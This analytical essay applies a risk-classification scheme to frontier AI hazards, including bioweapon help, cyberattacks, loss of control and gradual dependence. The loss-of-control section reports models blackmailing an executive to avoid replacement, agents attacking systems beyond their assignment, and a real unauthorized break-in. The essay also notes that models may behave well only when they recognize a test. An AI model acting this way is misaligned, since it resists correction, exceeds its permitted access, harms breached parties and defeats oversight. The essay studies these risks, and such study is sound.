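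The two sides later moved closer. In 2009 Aven and Renn jointly defined risk as uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity with respect to something that people value. The definition does not mention probability, which suits Aven, and it includes human values, which Renn had always insisted on. They published a joint book on risk management in 2010. Both also belonged to the group that prepared a paper on the foundations of the field for the Society for Risk Analysis (Aven, Andersen and colleagues 2015). This suggests that Renn did not regard the difference over probability as fundamental, though none of it is a reply to the specific proposals of 2006.

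### Stirling's four kinds of incertitude

Andrew Stirling, a British researcher on science policy who had written about precaution with Renn, takes the opposite approach. He asks how well people understand the probabilities and how well they understand the possible outcomes. The table shows his four answers, with the Council's classes added.

| | Outcomes well understood | Outcomes disputed or poorly understood |
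|---|---|---|
| **Probabilities well understood** | risk (Damocles, Cassandra, Medusa) | ambiguity (no class) |
| **Probabilities poorly understood** | uncertainty (Cyclops) | ignorance (Pythia, Pandora's Box) |

Stirling's terms are easy to confuse with Klinke and Renn's. His "uncertainty" fits Cyclops, which they label complex, and the classes they label uncertain fall under his "ignorance". The two classes they label ambiguous are ordinary risk in his scheme, at least if experts know as much about them as the definitions imply.

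None of the Council's six classes falls under Stirling's category of ambiguity. This is partly because the Council had no class for a known probability with unknown damage. But the category also covers cases where people disagree about which outcomes count as harm or how to compare them, even after the outcome has occurred. In 2003, British field trials found fewer weeds in plots of genetically modified beet than in plots of conventional beet. A farmer could see this as better weed control and a conservationist as less food for birds, and more precise weed counts would not have settled the disagreement.

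This accounts for expert disputes better than the six classes do. It also avoids forcing each risk into a single class, because Stirling's four terms describe states of knowledge, and several may apply to different aspects of the same technology. But his division does not treat duration, spread or delay separately, so on its own it cannot explain why a persistent chemical deserves more caution than a short-lived one that people know equally little about.

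According to Aven, Stirling concludes from his division that using risk assessment is irrational and unscientific without strong knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes. A Bayesian would assign a probability anyway and state how weak the evidence is. Stirling would rather have the analyst compare scenarios, consult people with different views and keep the decision reversible.

His warning is justified when officials treat a guess as a measurement, as the history of reactor safety shows. But a government that must choose between two dangers, as with DDT and malaria, will weigh one likelihood against the other even if nobody writes down any numbers. Writing the numbers down at least lets critics see what the government assumed. Klinke and Renn take a middle position: they let analysts estimate what they can, but outside the normal area they do not want the estimate alone to decide the matter.

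### Would two officials choose the same class?

A classification is of little use if the result depends on who applies it. Yet no published study seems to have tested whether different people, working independently, put the same risk in the same class.

Such a test would be fairly cheap. A researcher could give thirty short dossiers to several officials and count how often they agree. The raw count would flatter the scheme, because some agreement happens by chance. Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

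kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two officials agree on 18 of 30 risks, or 60 per cent. If both use all six classes equally often, chance alone would produce about 17 per cent agreement, and kappa is about 0.52, which is moderate. But if each puts 70 per cent of the risks in Pythia and 6 per cent in each other class, chance would produce 51 per cent agreement, and kappa falls to about 0.19, which is poor. The second pattern could well occur with new technologies, because "uncertain" is usually a safe answer for them.

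A 2001 experiment by Kara Morgan and colleagues on a related method gives some grounds for hope. In it, 218 risk managers ranked health and safety risks at an imaginary school from written descriptions. The rankings were fairly similar across individuals and groups, even when people disagreed about which attributes mattered most. Agreement was lower for a set of risks that varied more. The managers also had an easier task than a panel using the six classes, because the descriptions gave them facts that a real panel would have to establish for itself.

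The Council's members disagreed about how uncertain the risks of genetically modified crops were but still assigned them to the Pythia class, so people may be able to agree on a class without agreeing on every rating. But the members made that decision together, and nobody knows which class each would have chosen alone.

Simple agreement would also be too crude a test, because some mix-ups do more harm than others. Confusing Damocles with Cyclops may make little difference to a town on a river. But if one official classes a weedkiller as Medusa and another classes it as Pythia, the first will hold public meetings to reassure people while the second restricts its use.

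## Four frontier AI hazards put through the decision tree

Nobody seems to have published a classification of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) under the Council's six classes. Klinke and Renn developed the classes two decades before such systems existed, and their examples include nothing similar. Renn has since written about AI as a tool for detecting new risks early, but he doesn't seem to have assigned it to a class. *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung?* (Renn, 2025), a lecture on how people perceive new threats, lists climate change, species loss, corruption, political extremism and other systemic risks, but mentions neither AI nor the six classes.

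The assignments below are therefore new. They follow Klinke and Renn's questions, but neither has endorsed them, and a panel of the kind they proposed might decide differently.

### Why AI has to be split

The decision tree classifies one hazard with one profile at a time. An official who tried to classify "AI" as a single hazard would get stuck at the question of how much damage is possible, because a forged invoice and an epidemic do very different amounts of damage. Klinke and Renn split climate change into gradual and sudden change for a similar reason.

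AI risk researchers already make such divisions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates misuse by people, misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and systemic risks, some of which build up gradually. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions and traces, step by step, how it could lead to harm.

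Much of the risk from frontier AI falls under four hazards: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks by or with AI, loss of human control over AI systems, and gradual dependence that erodes human influence. Treating them separately makes each one easier to classify but hides how they are connected. The same model can write malicious code, answer a terrorist's questions and run a company's accounts, so one weakness in it could increase several risks at once, much as one tsunami disabled twelve of Fukushima's generators.

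This section assesses each hazard for the whole world over the next ten years, except for gradual dependence, which would take decades. Three of the tree's five questions have the same answer for all four hazards. Scientists know something about each hazard, each could exceed at least one threshold, and public fear is never the only reason for concern. A hazard's class therefore depends on what experts know about its damage and probability.

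### The survey of 272 experts

One way to estimate a probability is to ask experts. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was in the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

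| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10 per cent. Saeri and colleagues point out that such a level would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That would put most of AI in the Council's prohibited area, and the official could stop there.

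The figures are too weak for that because they are averages of what people believe, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as real-world frequencies. The confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1 to 27.5 per cent, covers how much the average might change with another group of similar experts, not any error they share. Some of the experts surveyed had nominated themselves, and people who choose to work on a danger may well overrate it. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but they were judging a much worse disaster, with 800 million deaths.

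The experts may also have had very different events in mind. One who expected a $100 billion cyberattack and one who expected an engineered plague would both have put their points on "catastrophic". Nor does the survey give the chance of at least one catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance and were independent, it would be:

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%

But the risks are probably linked, which would make the figure lower. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for it.

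The survey shows that many specialists take these dangers seriously, but it doesn't make any of the probabilities known in the sense needed for the Damocles or Cassandra class. It is more useful for comparing the hazards. According to Saeri and colleagues, past events can partly anchor the estimates for some risks, such as cybercrime, but misalignment has no historical record.

### Help with biological weapons

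Klinke and Renn put biological weapons in the Cyclops class long before chatbots could answer questions about them. The question is whether AI changes that classification.

Experts know the possible damage from a biological attack about as well as they do for natural pandemics. Past attacks have been small. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo failed with biological weapons in the 1990s despite having money and trained scientists. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill far more, perhaps as many as the roughly 50 million who died in the 1918 influenza, or more. Such pathogens are known to cause pandemics, so the uncertain part of the causal link is how much AI would help somebody produce one of them.

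The best direct evidence comes from a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. In the summer of 2025 they divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and the other had only the internet. Both attempted laboratory tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but even that could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6.

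This is mildly reassuring, but so few people finished the workflow that the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. By a rough calculation, AI would have had to raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 22 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant difference. The participants also used models from mid-2025. Newer models have since overtaken them, and there seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models.

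Even an exact figure for AI's effect would not give the probability of an attack. Suppose that 100 people or groups try to make such a weapon over ten years, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 13 per cent. The low and high ends of the trial's range give 7 and 23 per cent. But if AI also encourages 1,000 people to try instead of 100, the chance is about 75 per cent. The result depends heavily on how many people try, which no laboratory trial can measure. Cyclops fits this hazard well because Klinke and Renn intended the class partly for risks whose probability depends on human behaviour.

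Developers have taken precautions without knowing the probability. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes this as a pattern among several companies in 2025. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In each case a company was judging its own product. Being unable to rule out a danger also reflects a gap in the evidence, so these decisions don't show that the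 probability is high.

An epidemic would develop within weeks or months and might pass in a few years, although the deaths would be irreversible. The source of the danger can last much longer. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, so nobody can recall them. A published model resembles a persistent chemical in this one respect.

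Biological misuse therefore stays in Cyclops. A larger trial with current models would improve the estimate but probably not change the class, because the number of attempts would still be unknown. The hazard would move to Pandora's Box if AI helped people create organisms whose potential damage nobody could put a limit on. In December 2024, for example, 38 scientists warned about "mirror bacteria", made of mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Reliable controls on the sale of laboratory-made DNA might instead make successful misuse demonstrably rare and bring the hazard closer to Damocles.

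### Cyberattacks by or with AI

The costliest cyberattack so far is usually said to be NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's modelled an attack on a major payment system that would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, 350 times as much as NotPetya. With figures this far apart, the possible damage is not known well enough for the Cyclops class. The probability is also uncertain, so the hazard starts in Pythia.

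The capabilities of AI are much better documented. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on cyber tasks of graded difficulty. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it found that models completed apprentice-level tasks about half the time, compared with roughly a tenth of the time in early 2024. It measured the difficulty of longer tasks by how long a human expert would need for them, and found that the length models could manage alone was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, it becomes eight times as long in two years:

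2^(24/8) = 8

Newer models have improved faster than this trend. In spring 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack that ends in control of a company's network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show how the model would do against a well-protected company. In September 2026 OpenAI judged that its GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's own scale for cyber danger, and restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

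AI has also been involved in real break-ins. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few, with AI doing most of the work. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during wrongly configured tests. Nobody had authorized the agents to enter these systems. These incidents establish the causal link for ordinary break-ins, but none of them caused anything close to catastrophic damage.

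Incidents could eventually show how large the damage can get. Suppose that 100 attacks a year cost at least $10 million each, and that larger attacks become rarer according to a power law, a pattern that statisticians often find in losses:

attacks a year that cost at least L = 100 × ($10 million / L)^a

Over a century there would be 10,000 such attacks, and the largest would cost roughly:

$10 million × 10,000^(1/a)

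This is $100 billion if a is 1 and about $5 trillion if a is 0.7. A year or two of complete records would distinguish fairly well between these two values of a, so better reporting could greatly reduce the uncertainty.

The calculation has two weak points. First, the largest attacks may not follow the same law as ordinary ones, because they would need a way to spread, such as a flaw in software that half the world's banks share, which may never show up in small incidents. Second, the tools keep changing. Records from 2024 describe attackers with much weaker AI, and defenders can also use the newer models to find and repair flaws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it remains uncertain which side will benefit more. A steep rise in AI test performance therefore does not translate directly into a steep rise in damage.

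Most victims of a cyberattack can restore their systems within days or weeks. However, they cannot take back stolen secrets, and a power company may wait more than a year to replace a large transformer. The damage usually follows quickly, except when intruders hide in a network for months before they act.

The hazard is still in Pythia but is moving towards Cyclops. It would belong in Cyclops if insurers and engineers could agree on the largest plausible loss. If researchers instead discovered a way to disable much of the world's infrastructure for years, it would belong in Pandora.

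### Loss of human control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. This becomes a catastrophe only if a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, keeps them from correcting it, and does great harm.

There is good evidence for the first step. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. Each model worked as an email agent and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80 per cent or more. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. A later AISI simulation, reported by the news site The Next Web in September 2026, left more room for choice. GPT-6 Astra,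 with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3 per cent.

Such behaviour also occurred outside the laboratory, in the break-in at Hugging Face. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated the incident in August 2026 and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. This suggests that a system can take unauthorized actions on a large scale for a trivial purpose, without aiming to escape.

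The evidence for the second step is much weaker. OpenAI took about a week after the attack to find and contain its agents, which was a lapse in oversight but not a lasting loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February before these incidents, concluded that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ways. It found that experts disagreed widely about the likelihood, and it warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaved well only when it recognized a test, its results would look better than they should, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

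For the third step there are only arguments, since no system has escaped control for long enough to show what it would do. The total probability is the product of the three steps, each estimated on the assumption that the previous one has happened. Two people might fill in the gaps like this:

pessimist: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 43%

optimist: 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.1%

Both sets of figures are invented. The recent incidents make the optimist's 0.1 for the first step hard to defend. But even if she raised it to 0.9, her total would still be only 0.9 per cent, because most of the disagreement is about the later steps.

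Loss of control belongs in either Pythia or Pandora's Box, because experts do not know how much damage is possible. The Council wanted analysts to set sensible limits to the harm they considered, and for loss of control, informed people place those limits anywhere from an expensive shutdown of data centres to the end of humanity. One could argue for Cyclops because the worst outcome is known to be everyone dying, but naming a worst case is different from estimating the damage.

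Klinke and Renn's two definitions of these classes lead to different answers. The 1999 definition is based on spread and duration, and it puts the hazard in Pandora's Box because an irreversible loss of control would be worldwide and permanent almost by definition. The 2002 definition is based on proof of the causal link. Someone who thinks the incidents of 2026 show the link would choose Pythia, while someone who thinks they show only the first of three steps would choose Pandora.

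Under the 2002 definition, if an AI system copied itself to other computers and evaded its developer for a month, the hazard would move from Pandora to Pythia, because the causal link would be much better established. In Klinke and Renn's diagram, that is a step towards the normal area, so the official would record progress even though the event was very bad news. The 1999 definition avoids this, which is a good reason to prefer it here.

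On present evidence, Pandora's Box is the better choice. The delay could range from hours to years, depending on whether a system acts at once or only after people rely on it. The hazard would move towards Damocles if researchers found a dependable way to check how a model will behave outside tests and showed that failures were rare. It could even become a normal risk if experts established that people could always shut down and replace a failed system with tolerable losses.

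### Gradual dependence

In this case, people and institutions hand over more and more decisions to AI because it makes them well and cheaply, until they can no longer take back control. This can happen without anything going wrong with any particular system. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the website of the expert survey, defines a similar risk, the loss of human agency, which might leave people disempowered or "cognitively enfeebled".

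Loss of skill is the easiest part for researchers to measure. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one suspicious growth in 28.4 per cent of the earlier patients but only 22.4 per cent of the later ones. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but a fall of six percentage points within months is large enough to take seriously. Airlines know the problem well, and aviation authorities encourage pilots to practise flying by hand.

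A doctor who has lost some skill can still vote, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose political influence as AI replaces them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, soldiers and taxpayers. If AI can replace people in most of these roles, strikes and boycotts lose their force, and elections may matter less too. Saeri and colleagues use this argument to explain why experts expected the centralization of power to remain dangerous even with pragmatic measures.

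The nearest historical parallel is oil. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and the political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Ten years later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such general effect. The parallel is therefore suggestive at best, and it remains a credible assumption that dependence on AI would cause humans to lose influence.

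The damage would be slow to reverse. Suppose that a tax office lets AI assess every return, that 8 per cent of its staff leave each year, and that newcomers never learn to do the work themselves. The share of staff who still can is:

after 10 years: 0.92^10 ≈ 43%

after 20 years: 0.92^20 ≈ 19%

The office could rebuild the skill while it still had people to teach it, so the process is reversible at first and much less so later. Nobody can say how far the damage would go, and it would spread to every country that adopted the technology. Gradual dependence therefore belongs in Pandora's Box on either definition.

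People who find the argument convincing will disagree. If they think the loss is probable, large and several decades away, the hazard belongs in the Cassandra class for them. The usual reaction to the hazard also fits that class, because warnings about a helpful assistant that does its job well are easy to ignore. Renn calls one pattern of risk perception "creeping danger", in which people cannot sense the hazard, the effect comes much later, and their judgement depends mainly on whom they trust.

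The expert survey cannot settle the matter, because it covered only five years. Harm certain to arrive in 2050 would have scored close to zero. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts found it easier to imagine a catastrophe from security risks than from slow social change. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most.

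The hazard could move to Cassandra if long-term data showed, for instance, that governments that automated more of their work became steadily less responsive to voters. It could move towards the normal area if institutions regularly switched off their AI systems for a week as a test and carried on without much trouble.

### Fraud and other frequent harms

The four classifications do not cover fraud, the AI harm that an ordinary person is most likely to meet. It belongs to another of the 24 risks, which MIT defines as the use of AI for fraud, scams, blackmail and similar manipulation. A criminal might use AI to imitate a manager's voice and persuade an employee to transfer €20,000. The damage from one such fraud is small and familiar, so the tree's second question puts it in the normal area, as it does a car crash, even though a million such frauds would cost €20 billion.

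The survey's experts, by contrast, gave all 24 risks, including fraud, at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic measures. They were estimating harm over five years, whereas the tree is applied to one event at a time. Losses from many small frauds can add up to $100 billion without a single disaster. Harm from leaks of private data and unfair decisions about loans or jobs can accumulate in the same way. Banks, courts and consumer agencies can deal with these harms by routine methods, as long as somebody also tracks the total harm.

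### The provisional classes

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Gradual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible damage** | roughly known from past pandemics | uncertain by a factor of hundreds | unknown, up to extinction | unknown |
| **Probability** | unknown, depends on how many people try | uncertain and changing | unknown | disputed |
| **Causal link** | shown for pathogens, uncertain for AI's contribution | shown for ordinary break-ins | shown for unauthorized actions, not for lasting escape | credible assumption |
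| **Persistency** | a few years, but nobody can recall published models | mostly days to weeks | possibly permanent | decades, harder to reverse with time |
| **Delay** | weeks to months | usually short | hours to years | decades |
| **Class** | Cyclops | Pythia, moving towards Cyclops | Pandora's Box, or Pythia if the incidents of 2026 prove the link | Pandora's Box, or Cassandra for those who think it probable |
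| **Finding that would change it** | organisms whose damage nobody can bound (to Pandora's Box) | agreement on the largest plausible loss (to Cyclops) | a dependable check on untested behaviour, with rare failures (towards Damocles) | long-term data linking automation to less responsive governments (to Cassandra) |

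## Which class AI as a whole is said to belong to, and what each answer would require

The best-known people in the dispute over AI usually judge the technology as a whole, and most of their positions resemble one of the Council's classes or areas. None of them uses the Greek names, so the labels here are an interpretation. A label fits only if the position also meets the conditions of the class.

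### Hinton and Bengio as Cassandra

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. At the Nobel banquet in December 2024, he said that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. Later that month he told the BBC that he saw a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years.

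Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. When the panel published its first report in July 2026, he said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Both men resemble Cassandra because they know the subject, warn of disaster and see development continue anyway. But governments now listen. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026. Close to 50 had done so in 2025, and three in 2017.

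The Cassandra class also requires a probability that experts know to be high. Hinton's figure is high for extinction, but he doesn't claim to know it. In a 2024 talk he said that his own impression was above 50 per cent, and that he gave a lower figure to allow for colleagues who disagreed. Bengio's statement contains no probability. The claim that nobody can guarantee safety would be true whether the chance of disaster was 1 per cent or 50, so the statement describes a Pythia risk better than a Cassandra risk. The UN panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) doesn't predict a severe loss of control, but it doesn't treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

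It is also doubtful that AI has the delay a Cassandra risk requires. In a Cassandra risk, the long delay comes between the triggering event and the damage, whereas much of Hinton's thirty years may pass before anyone builds a dangerous enough system. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2056 is not a delayed risk in this sense, because the damage would follow the impact at once. The label could still fit if today's development decisions count as the trigger, as emissions do for climate change. This works if the decisions are hard to undo, which is plausible where institutions come to depend on AI but less so for a system that nobody has built yet.

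If Hinton and Bengio were right about the danger, voluntary commitments, the main strategy for Cassandra risks, would seem far too weak, and neither of them relies on it. In October 2025 both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it.

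### LeCun and the academic critics as Medusa

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks such warnings are badly exaggerated. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a wish to dominate. Some animals evolved that wish because it helped them survive and reproduce, and a machine would have it only if somebody built it in.

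The break-in at Hugging Face weakens this argument somewhat, because the agents could do harm without wanting to dominate anyone. LeCun is still right that a capable machine need not want power for its own sake.

Academic critics question the quality of the warnings. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, drawn from a search of two databases in September 2024. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of tipping points. Some papers assumed that machines would become conscious, and one assumed that machines would develop motives once they were aware of their own mortality. Bareis and colleagues want regulators to focus less on the worst imaginable outcome and more on how companies build AI into society now.

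The criticism of the papers is largely convincing, but a danger can be serious even if the papers about it are badly argued. The review by Bareis and colleagues excludes blogs, books and commentaries, which they note dominate this debate. It also excludes most of the safety tests that companies and government institutes publish, and its search ended nearly two years before the incidents of 2026.

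The critics' position also only partly meets the conditions for Medusa. LeCun comes close, because he thinks the danger is known to be small. Bareis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove or disprove these predictions, only judge how plausible they are. Because that is a claim about ignorance, it fits Pythia or Pandora's Box better. They would also have little use for the Medusa strategies, since they want stricter rules for the harms AI already causes, and a campaign to build public confidence would work against that.

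### Nuclear war and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it. According to Bareis and colleagues, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning almost word for word in the European Parliament that September.

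Klinke and Renn put infectious diseases and nuclear weapons in Cyclops, so comparing AI to them suggests that it belongs there too. People who think of nuclear power stations instead of nuclear weapons would choose Damocles.

Damocles fits AI poorly because the class requires a low and well-known probability. In *Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk* (2023), the sociologist Isabel Kusche describes how analysts replace missing statistics for rare reactor accidents with experts' judgements. She argues that without some way to calculate or rationally assess a risk, the word "risk" is "hardly more than an empty signifier" for everything that can go wrong. Reactor engineers can check their judgements against thousands of reactor-years of experience, but there is no such record and no agreed model for a catastrophe caused by AI.

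The Cyclops class allows an unknown probability but requires experts to know the possible damage. For a pandemic, epidemiologists can use the influenza of 1918 as a benchmark. For AI as a whole, the only benchmark is the death of everyone, which is little help in estimating how bad a more likely disaster would be. Cyclops fits best when somebody makes a pathogen with the help of AI, since the result would be a pandemic.

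The signatories may only have meant that the three dangers deserve equal priority. That is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that governments should handle them the same way.

### Yudkowsky and Soares and the prohibited area

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals an AI system acquires in training, and that a superintelligence would pursue its goals whether or not people could survive as a result. It would win any conflict, so humanity would have no second chance. They therefore want an international treaty to halt development, with monitoring so strict that nobody could privately own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024.

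Their position belongs in the prohibited area, where the Council demanded a ban or moratorium in extreme cases. Critics mostly accept that developers don't fully control what a system learns, but they doubt that a system trained on human writing and feedback would have goals so hostile to human life, or that the first dangerous system would be strong enough to win outright. Both sides can find support in the 2026 incidents, because the agents ignored their limits but people noticed and stopped them.

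A risk can enter the prohibited area without being nearly certain, because an extreme product of probability and damage is enough. With eight billion people alive, even a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction gives:

0.001 × 8 billion = 8 million expected deaths

On this reckoning, a person could think Yudkowsky and Soares almost certainly wrong and still support a halt. But the same formula would prohibit anything that somebody could imagine having a tiny chance of causing extinction. A prohibition therefore has to start from a well-founded suspicion, as the Council required for persistent and widespread dangers. The Council also allowed an exception where society agrees to run a risk for its benefits. That would need a real public decision, and so far AI companies have made most decisions about development themselves.

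A halt would be easier to enforce because computing power is concentrated in two countries. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The two governments could therefore stop most of the largest training runs, but they are rivals, and each would fear that the other was cheating.

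### What the surveys show

Cassandra and Medusa both require experts to broadly agree, and several surveys provide evidence on whether they do. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, and the researcher Severin Field surveyed AI specialists, while the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) mainly surveyed AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting other events. The Pew Research Center asked American experts and the American public the same questions, while Gallup and Reuters/Ipsos polled only the public.

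| Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | median chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment through AI: 5 or 10%, depending on the wording |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | 169 experts and superforecasters | median chance of extinction through AI by 2100: 3% among AI specialists, 0.38% among superforecasters |
| Field, published 2025 | 111 AI experts | 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
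| AAAI, published 2025 | 475 people, mostly researchers | about 70% opposed halting research on human-level AI until people can fully control it |
| Pew, 2024 | 1,013 experts and 5,410 US adults | more concerned than excited about AI: 15% of experts, 51% of the public |
| Gallup, 2025 | 3,128 US adults | 80% wanted safety rules even if these slowed development |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | 4,415 US adults | 61% thought that AI could threaten humanity's future |

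The Pew figures resemble Medusa, with a worried public and relaxed experts, but the question was about the growing use of AI in daily life, which includes jobs, privacy and much else besides catastrophe. The gap almost disappeared when Pew asked about regulation, with 56 per cent of the experts and 58 per cent of the public worrying more that the government would do too little than that it would do too much.

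Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, while many others put it close to zero. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and nobody can check such estimates against experience, but they do show a lack of consensus among researchers. According to Computer Weekly, the first international report on AI safety found the same split in 2024.

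Field found two camps among experts, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent that may escape control. Only 21 per cent of the experts he surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would take similar steps, such as gathering resources or avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts tended to know the fewest safety concepts. This may be because they haven't read enough to become worried, or because they find the danger too implausible to read about.

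In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants debate the question for several weeks. The discussion clarified the two positions but barely changed them, as in the Council's dispute over genetically modified crops. At the end, the median sceptic still put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 0.1 per cent, and the median worried participant at about 20 per cent.

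These surveys all predate the incidents of summer 2026, so opinions may have shifted. On the evidence so far, catastrophic AI risk meets neither Cassandra's conditions nor Medusa's, because each label depends on a view that a large share of experts reject.

### Prescribed measures and existing ones

Most of the measures that Klinke and Renn recommend had at least a partial counterpart for AI by November 2026.

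| Prescribed measure | Main classes | Counterpart in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and staged release | Damocles, Pythia, Pandora's Box | companies limit access to some dangerous functions | an outside authority that has to approve each stage |
| Strict liability and insurance | Damocles, Cyclops | EU product liability rules that cover software | compulsory cover for very large losses |
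| Licensing and independent control | Damocles, Cyclops | tests by government institutes and outside organizations | a general duty to pass them before release |
| Monitoring and early warning | Cyclops, Pythia | incident reports in the EU and California | one system for all countries |
| Codes of conduct | Cassandra | more than 40 frameworks and guidelines | evidence that they work |
| Public participation | Cassandra, Medusa | consultations and small experiments | a say in whether a system goes on sale |
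| Substitutes | Pandora's Box, Damocles | research, and specialized AI for single tasks | a safer system with the same range of uses |

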